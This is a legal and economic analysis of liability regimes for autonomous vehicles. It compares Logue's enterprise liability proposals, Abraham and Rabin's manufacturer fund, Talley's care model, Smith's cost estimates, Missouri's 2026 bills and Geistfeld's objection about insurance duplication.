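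If car B is the old one, the passenger can claim from car A's maker instead. If both are old, current law applies. If a fraction *q* of cars is covered and cars collide at random, both cars are covered in *q*² of two-car collisions, one is covered in 2*q*(1 − *q*), and neither is covered in (1 − *q*)². When half of all cars are covered, half of these collisions involve one covered car and one exempt car. Logue mentions that higher compulsory insurance might ease the transition. It would help here, provided negligence suits survived, because car B's maker could recover the whole loss if driver A had to carry $100,000 of cover.

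The statute Logue sketched in 2026 would apparently lack this breadth because it covers only AI systems. If car A is an ordinary car, its maker would owe nothing under that statute, and car B's maker would pay the full $100,000. For a car that either a person or a computer can drive, someone would again have to determine which was driving.

The statute might also protect the careless driver. Read literally, its bar on state tort claims would stop the passenger from suing driver A, because her injury arose out of the use of car B. Logue's model is workers' compensation, which generally bars suits against the employer but not against an outsider who injured the worker. Congress could likewise preserve the claim against driver A.

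### Abraham and Rabin's scheme

Abraham, of the University of Virginia, and Rabin, of Stanford, propose a scheme called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, which would cover only autonomous vehicles and would begin once they are common. It would compensate occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of an autonomous vehicle, which is almost Logue's wording. It would not cover property damage or injuries that the owner caused by, for example, neglecting maintenance or failing to install a software update. Cars that need a person to take over on request would be excluded, because Abraham and Rabin do not think it worth litigating whether the person or the system caused each crash.

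A federal fund would pay these benefits:

- medical expenses without a ceiling, less small deductibles and copayments
- up to $1 million in lost wages
- up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from specified long-term injuries
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone killed

In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue over defects, although Abraham and Rabin would let states allow punitive damages for egregious wrongdoing. Victims could still sue outsiders such as hackers. Makers would finance the fund, at first in proportion to market share. Once there was enough data, each would pay according to the frequency and size of claims arising from its own vehicles, so a maker with safer cars would pay less.

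The scheme would start when autonomous vehicles make up 25 percent of all registered vehicles in the United States. Until then, existing negligence and product liability law would govern every crash. Abraham and Rabin think it would be unfair and politically unwise to put a small number of new vehicles under a very different regime, especially before anyone knows what problems those vehicles will cause. They call the 25 percent figure a placeholder. The wait could be long. They cite a forecast that adoption of highly automated vehicles will reach between 25 and 87 percent by 2045.

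At the threshold, if all cars drove equally far and were equally likely to crash, about 6 percent of two-car collisions would be between autonomous vehicles, 38 percent would be mixed, with one autonomous and one human-driven car, and 56 percent would involve only human drivers. Mixed collisions would therefore make up six of every seven two-car collisions involving an autonomous vehicle. The rules for mixed collisions would matter most when the scheme began, yet Abraham and Rabin leave part of them unsettled.

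Under their proposal, the passenger in car B would collect from the fund. They would prefer to abolish her negligence claim against driver A, but if that proved politically impossible, she could sue him only for losses the fund did not cover. Car B's maker would thus pay, through its assessments, for most or all of the harm driver A caused.

Abraham and Rabin consider three ways to compensate driver A if he is also hurt, but do not choose among them. First, he could keep his present right to sue, which would mean more litigation over the design of autonomous systems. Second, he could claim from the fund regardless of fault, which would encourage makers to design cars that avoid bad drivers. Buyers of autonomous cars would then be paying for his injuries, so Abraham and Rabin suggest that a temporary tax credit could offset this expense. Third, the law could require him to buy insurance for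 his own injuries, which would spare those buyers the expense but weaken the makers' incentive. Some drivers would not buy this insurance, since about 13 percent already go without the liability insurance their states require.

As a compromise for the worst drivers, they say that some injuries do not "arise out of" the autonomous vehicle's operation. Examples are injuries to a driver who rear-ends an autonomous vehicle that has nearly stopped, or who drives recklessly while drunk, when the autonomous vehicle had little to do with the crash. They would treat a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car the same way, so Mrs. Arnold, who hurried into the street without looking, might get nothing. The victim's fault still decides these claims, but as a question of causation.

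A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, raises the same difficulty more generally. It may be hard to say when an autonomous vehicle should be held responsible for a crash, because rain, snow, signals from nearby vehicles and the theft of metal from smart roadways could all contribute. Logue's test is open to the same dispute, since a car waiting at a red light is in use when somebody hits it from behind, but its maker would surely object to paying.

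### Whether human drivers would take less care

The Columbia law professor Eric Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, used an economic model to ask which liability rules work when people and computers share the road. It has two parties, a potential injurer and a potential victim, who take amounts of care *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵥ at costs of *w*ᵢ and *w*ᵥ per unit. More care by either lowers the probability of a crash, *p*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵥ), and a crash does harm *H*. The total cost to society is

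*p*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵥ) × *H* + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *w*ᵥ*x*ᵥ.

The dollar-for-dollar rule that sets a carmaker's best level of care now applies to both parties at once. If the injurer pays for every crash, the victim bears only *w*ᵥ*x*ᵥ, the cost of her own care, so in the model she takes none. Negligence avoids this because a careful injurer owes nothing and the victim bears the loss.

Talley then supposes that some injurers have autonomous cars. These injurers can no longer take care in the moment. They can take care only in the design, which determines how many kinds of dangerous situation the software can handle. He assumes that the software avoids every crash in those situations and behaves unpredictably in others. This assumption fits a list of programmed responses better than software that learns from driving data, which may cope with situations that nobody specified.

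In the model, product liability produces efficient care under either negligence or strict liability with a defense that reduces or removes the payment to a careless victim, as long as human drivers must also take reasonable care. Without that defense, strict liability leads people who still drive themselves to take too little care. Talley reports that several states, including Oklahoma and Pennsylvania, refuse to apply their usual defenses for victim carelessness to product claims.

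Logue's 2019 rule looks like the version that fails, because he describes no reduction in compensation for careless victims. Suppose that slowing down at intersections costs driver A $100 a year in time and saves $200 in expected injuries to himself. If a carmaker will pay for those injuries, he is $100 better off not slowing down. The danger is smaller than in this model, since people fear being hurt even when someone else will pay the bills, and the 2019 plan would probably pay nothing for pain. But Logue still has to address the weaker incentive to drive carefully.

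Logue would answer that carmakers would pass the losses on to auto insurers, which would then charge driver A more for driving badly. That works only if the scheme covers car A, because otherwise its maker has no new losses to pass on. A statute limited to AI systems would therefore weaken his best reply to Talley.

With the narrower scope, another of Talley's results would also apply to the proposal. Strict liability discourages people from adopting autonomous cars if human drivers remain under negligence, even with a defense for victim carelessness. The autonomous side is then liable for crashes that happen despite reasonable care, while a careful human driver is not, and the victim bears the loss. The 2019 plan avoids this difference by applying one rule to both kinds of car, at least once the older cars are off the road.

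## Effects on prices, insurance costs and innovation

Critics of wider liability for carmakers worry that it would delay cars that save lives. Crashes killed roughly 40,000 people in the United States in 2016. If autonomous cars did a tenth of the country's driving and killed half as many people per mile, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. A liability rule that delayed them by three years would then result in about 6,000 additional deaths, and it would have to prevent at least that many in some other way to justify the delay.

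Courts also give makers little credit for the crashes their cars prevent. Smith points out that a jury in a design case asks whether a reasonable change would have prevented the injury at issue. Injuries the same system prevented elsewhere, even tens of thousands of them, are generally irrelevant. A maker could therefore halve the number of crashes and still see its legal costs rise, because drivers and their insurers pay for most crashes today and makers pay for few.

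### Exposure and uncertainty

Smith divides the worry about liability into exposure, which is how much a company will owe, and uncertainty, which is not knowing how much. A company that can predict its exposure can include it in the price of the car, though the higher price slows adoption. If the company can't predict its exposure, it may delay the car or set a price that allows for the worst case, and its insurers may charge more or refuse to cover it.

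In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Rida Bazzi, a computer scientist there, say they think makers of autonomous vehicles have good reason to worry about liability. They argue that because these cars can sense so much more than people, a lawyer can claim after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Makers might then owe more in total even as crashes become rarer. Marchant and Bazzi also expect jurors to be harsh on an unfamiliar technology that hurts people after its makers promised safety, and to award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in past car cases.

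Two of their examples ended in settlements. In 2018 an Uber test car with a human operator killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking. In the other case, the police blamed Oscar Nilsson, the San Francisco motorcyclist, but his lawyer said General Motors settled to Nilsson's satisfaction.

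The Uber case is weak evidence of unfairness to makers, since Uber had made its own car less safe. Nilsson's case is stronger evidence, but neither case reached a jury, so they are better evidence of what companies fear than of what jurors do. The $243 million verdict against Tesla in *Benavides* fits the prediction more closely, although that case concerned driver assistance.

Logue's plan would remove much of this uncertainty. No jury would decide whether a design was defective, and the 2019 version would probably not allow damages for pain. Vladeck also thought that a predictable rule might encourage innovation. The remaining objection to Logue's plan is mostly that makers would pay for far more crashes than they do now.

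Insurers may be less reluctant than Smith feared. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Several kinds of liability policy already cover it without mentioning AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect specialized AI policies to develop like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

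Past warnings about liability and driving technology also now look overstated. In 1993 Stephen Roberts and colleagues told the Federal Highway Administration that fear of liability would likely deter companies from developing advanced vehicle control systems unless the federal government limited that liability. Smith notes that automakers went on to release many such systems without any special exemption, and that Volvo publicly promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. According to Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), autonomous vehicles have now covered more than 200 million miles in commercial service on US roads. This record doesn't prove that liability had no effect, since nobody knows how many projects companies dropped or postponed, but it makes it hard to believe that liability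 stops innovation altogether.

### Logue's reply: safer cars would cost less

Logue thinks his rule would bring autonomous cars to market faster. In the Cato Institute article, he argues that automakers would add the expected cost of crashes to the price of each car, so a safer car would carry a smaller liability "tax." If autonomous cars crash less, they would have a price advantage over new human-driven cars, and makers would hurry to sell them.

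Whether this works depends on which cars the rule covers. Suppose a human-driven car has expected crash losses of $1,000 a year and an autonomous car has $300. Suppose also that the two cost the same to build, that makers pass all their liability costs on to buyers, and that under current law the maker of the human-driven car pays a share of its crash losses close enough to zero to ignore.

| Cars under enterprise liability | Added to the human-driven car's price, per year | Added to the autonomous car's price, per year | Effect on the autonomous car |
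|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | $1,000 | $300 | $700 cheaper |
| Autonomous cars only | $0 | $300 | $300 more expensive |

The autonomous car is equally safe in both rows, but it has a price advantage only when the rule covers all cars.

Taking auto insurance into account makes the result in the second row less severe. If the owner of the human-driven car pays $400 a year for auto insurance and the owner of the autonomous car needs none, the autonomous car is still $100 a year cheaper to own. But Smith warns that buyers may not compare the total cost of ownership. The $100 saving is also far less than the $700 of harm that the autonomous car avoids, because victims, health insurers and taxpayers bear the other $600 of the human-driven car's losses.

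Logue's 2019 plan matches the first row. His 2026 statute covers only AI systems, so it looks more like the second. Logue says that enterprise liability can give "stronger incentives for safety-improving innovation than negligence." That may well be true among makers of autonomous cars, since one whose cars cause $200 of losses a year could undercut one whose cars cause $300. But buyers choosing between an autonomous car and a human-driven one would find the charge included only in the price of the autonomous car, even though it is safer. The size of the charge would also depend on how makers divide the losses from mixed collisions.

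### The Missouri bills

In 2026, Missouri legislators considered a liability rule that would apply only to autonomous cars. *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208* would have allowed cars without human drivers on the state's roads. It had no rule on civil liability until the state House added one in March. The owner of a fully autonomous vehicle would be responsible for any civil liability resulting from what its driving system did or failed to do. In negligence cases, courts would ask whether the system had driven as a "careful and prudent" human driver would.

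The clause differed greatly from enterprise liability. A victim suing for negligence would still have had to show careless driving, and the owner would have paid, whether or not the owner was also the maker. The clause would probably have added less than the full $300 to the autonomous car's cost in the example, because the owner would not have paid for crashes that a careful driver could not have avoided. A robotaxi company that develops and owns its cars would have paid for crashes and been able to improve the software. But a private buyer would have been responsible for software she couldn't change, which is close to the opposite of what Logue wants.

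Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, urged the Missouri Senate to drop the special treatment. It argued that nobody had shown existing liability law to be inadequate, and that dozens of states had authorized autonomous vehicles without such rules. According to BillSponsor's *Missouri House Bill 2069* (2026), the House passed the bill 96 to 48 on March 12, and a Senate committee endorsed it on April 20. KXCV (2026), a Missouri radio station, reported that the bill had stalled in the Senate, and it went no further before the session ended on May 15 (Intermodal Association of North America, *Missouri 2026*, 2026). It is unclear whether the liability clause affected the outcome.

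### What insurance claims show about driverless fleets

Logue's reply also assumes that autonomous cars are safer than human-driven ones. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi fleet, compared 25.3 million miles of fully autonomous driving by Waymo's cars with data on human drivers covering 500,000 insurance claims and more than 200 billion miles. They found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo, as Reason Foundation reported in April 2026. The invented example assumed a 70 percent reduction.

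Waymo has an interest in the result, although Swiss Re has its own reasons to want accurate figures. A bigger problem with applying the result to Logue's plan is that bodily injury claims in auto insurance are normally made against whoever is at fault. If a careless driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, there may be no claim against Waymo, but the car's maker might still have to pay under Logue's rule. The saving under his rule could therefore be smaller than 92 percent.

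The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths, which matters because fatal crashes account for more than a third of the total cost of crashes. Smith's figures of about 35,000 deaths a year over three trillion miles imply roughly 0.3 deaths in 25.3 million miles of ordinary traffic.

### Smith's cost estimate

In 2017, Smith roughly estimated how much liability might add to the cost of automated driving. He assumed that crashes would cost society $975 billion a year without automation, and that the industry would pay 54 percent of the crash costs that remained with it. He divided that amount among 260 million vehicles, which he assumed would drive themselves all the time. Private insurers now pay 54 percent of economic losses. Smith applied that share to all losses, including pain and loss of life, to allow for victims recovering more under product liability, and he calls the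 choice essentially arbitrary.

The industry's bill would be 0.54 × $975 billion = $526.5 billion a year, or $2,025 per vehicle. If automation cut crash costs by 80 percent, it would be $405. Smith's tables round these to $2,000 and $400, and they also show how much depends on the way a maker charges:

| How the maker charges | No safety gain | Crash costs halved | Crash costs down 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
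| In the price of each new car | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Yearly subscription | $2,000 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Per mile | 17 cents | 8 cents | 3 cents |

The first row is so high because it divides a year's losses for the whole fleet among the buyers of 17.5 million new cars. Smith also subtracts the roughly $520 a year that vehicle owners were already spending on liability insurance. If crash costs fell by 80 percent, the subscription would then save the owner about $100 a year.

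Logue's limit to economic loss would lower these figures. Smith says that counting only economic costs would cut them to a third, or about $675 and $135 a vehicle. But the 54 percent share does not fit Logue's plan, which would make manufacturers pay all the economic loss it covers. Medical bills, property damage and lost productivity most closely match the losses Logue lists. In the 2010 federal estimate that Smith used, they came to $176 billion of the $836 billion total, or 21 percent. At that rate, manufacturers would owe about $205 billion of the $975 billion. That is roughly $790 a vehicle with no safety gain, or $160 with an 80 percent reduction. The 2026 version would cost more per injury because its schedule includes non-pecuniary harm.

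Charges of this size probably wouldn't keep people away from autonomous cars. Smith compares them with the cost of fuel, which varied between 8 and 18 cents a mile from 1990 to 2015, after adjusting for inflation and fuel economy. These changes seem to have had little effect on how much Americans drove. But the comparison also counts against one of Logue's arguments. If costs in that range barely affect how much people drive, charging them for the residual risk would not reduce driving by much, though it might still affect which car they buy.

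### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld's most recent objection, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), concerns what buyers would pay for insurance. The paper starts from a common argument for strict enterprise liability. According to this argument, victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect because nobody can see how an AI system reached a decision, so the business should pay for every injury. Having to pay would give the business a reason to be careful, and its liability insurance would compensate the victims.

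Geistfeld replies that many of those victims already have insurance. A company's liability insurer routinely pays for injuries that the victim's own health policy also covers. Customers pay for the company's insurance through higher prices, so they are paying for two policies against the same injury. Strict enterprise liability would greatly increase this duplication because companies would pay for many more injuries. Geistfeld accepts that it might also make products safer than negligence does, given the problems of proof. But if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs, the rule harms the people it is supposed to protect. His view may carry weight with courts because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

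Suppose a car buyer's expected medical bills from crashes are $200 a year, all covered by her health insurance. Enterprise liability leads the maker to build a safer car, which cuts the bills to $180. The maker's liability insurer adds 25 percent for its expenses, so the car costs her $225 more a year. If her health premium stays the same, she pays that $225 for whatever pain and lost time the safer car spares her. If her health insurer stops covering crash injuries and lowers her premium by the full $200, she pays a net $25 for the same benefit.

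How strong the objection is therefore depends on what health insurers do. Smith notes that an insurer that has paid for an injury may be able to recover the money from whoever is liable, but it would have to pass the savings on, and recovering the money also costs money. For cars, the overlap with health insurance is also limited, since medical bills made up a little under 10 percent of the economic costs of crashes in 2010 ($23 billion of $242 billion). Disability insurance and cover for damage to the buyer's own car could also overlap with the maker's liability.

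Logue and Geistfeld draw opposite conclusions from the fact that victims have health insurance. Logue sees this as a problem because health insurers do not charge people more for driving badly or buying a dangerous car (his "first-party insurance externality"). Geistfeld argues that health insurance already compensates victims, so a second policy adds cost. Logue's 2019 article gives Geistfeld some support, since Logue concedes there that medical coverage is almost certainly much more expensive through auto insurers, because health insurers specialize in preventing wasteful treatment after an injury.

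Geistfeld and Logue do not answer each other in their abstracts. Geistfeld's article appeared in February 2026 and Logue's in March. Geistfeld acknowledges that strict liability might reduce risk by solving problems of proof, but his abstract does not address Logue's point that health insurance premiums do not reflect risky choices. Logue argues that automakers can reasonably include insurance coverage in their prices, but his abstract does not discuss the cost of duplicating the health and disability insurance that buyers already have.

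A statute could reduce the duplication by making carmakers pay only what health insurance does not. But then the medical costs it covers would stay out of car prices, which Logue objects to. Letting health insurers bill carmakers would put those costs into car prices but add a second round of claims handling. The choice depends on how much safer cars and drivers would become, which neither author's abstract estimates.

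### Costs that Logue leaves open

Logue does not say how long a maker would stay responsible for a car. In the earlier example, ten years of responsibility would add $10,000 to the price of a human-driven car and $3,000 to that of an autonomous one, before any discount for paying early. Smith put the average age of a vehicle at about eleven years, so a ten-year limit might leave around half the cars on the road with no maker responsible. A longer term would raise prices further and could burden established carmakers, which, Smith notes, already rely partly on new sales to pay for the liabilities of old cars. A new company would have no such liabilities. Smith prefers charging by the month or the mile, partly because a company can then adjust the charge as it learns how often its cars crash.

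Logue also asks what to do about the price gap between new cars and exempt used ones. A new autonomous car would have $3,000 of liability in its price, as in the second row of the price example, while a used human-driven car sold before the law took effect would have none. Some people would therefore keep their old cars longer, which would slow the shift to autonomous cars that Logue expects his rule to speed up. The higher compulsory insurance he mentions would narrow the gap by making old cars more expensive to drive.

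That would hurt low-income families most, and Logue asks how they could afford cars under his plan, since owning one helps people move up economically. He doesn't mention that the plan would also favor the better paid. Because it replaces lost income, an injured surgeon would collect far more than an injured cashier, even if both bought the same car and paid the same charge for crashes.

Driverless taxis might be a cheaper alternative to owning a car. Smith estimated that automating the driver's job on a typical UberX trip in Atlanta could save 85 cents of the $1.13 fare per mile. That saving is about ten times what the liability charge would be if crash costs were halved. Families in areas without such a service would still need a car.
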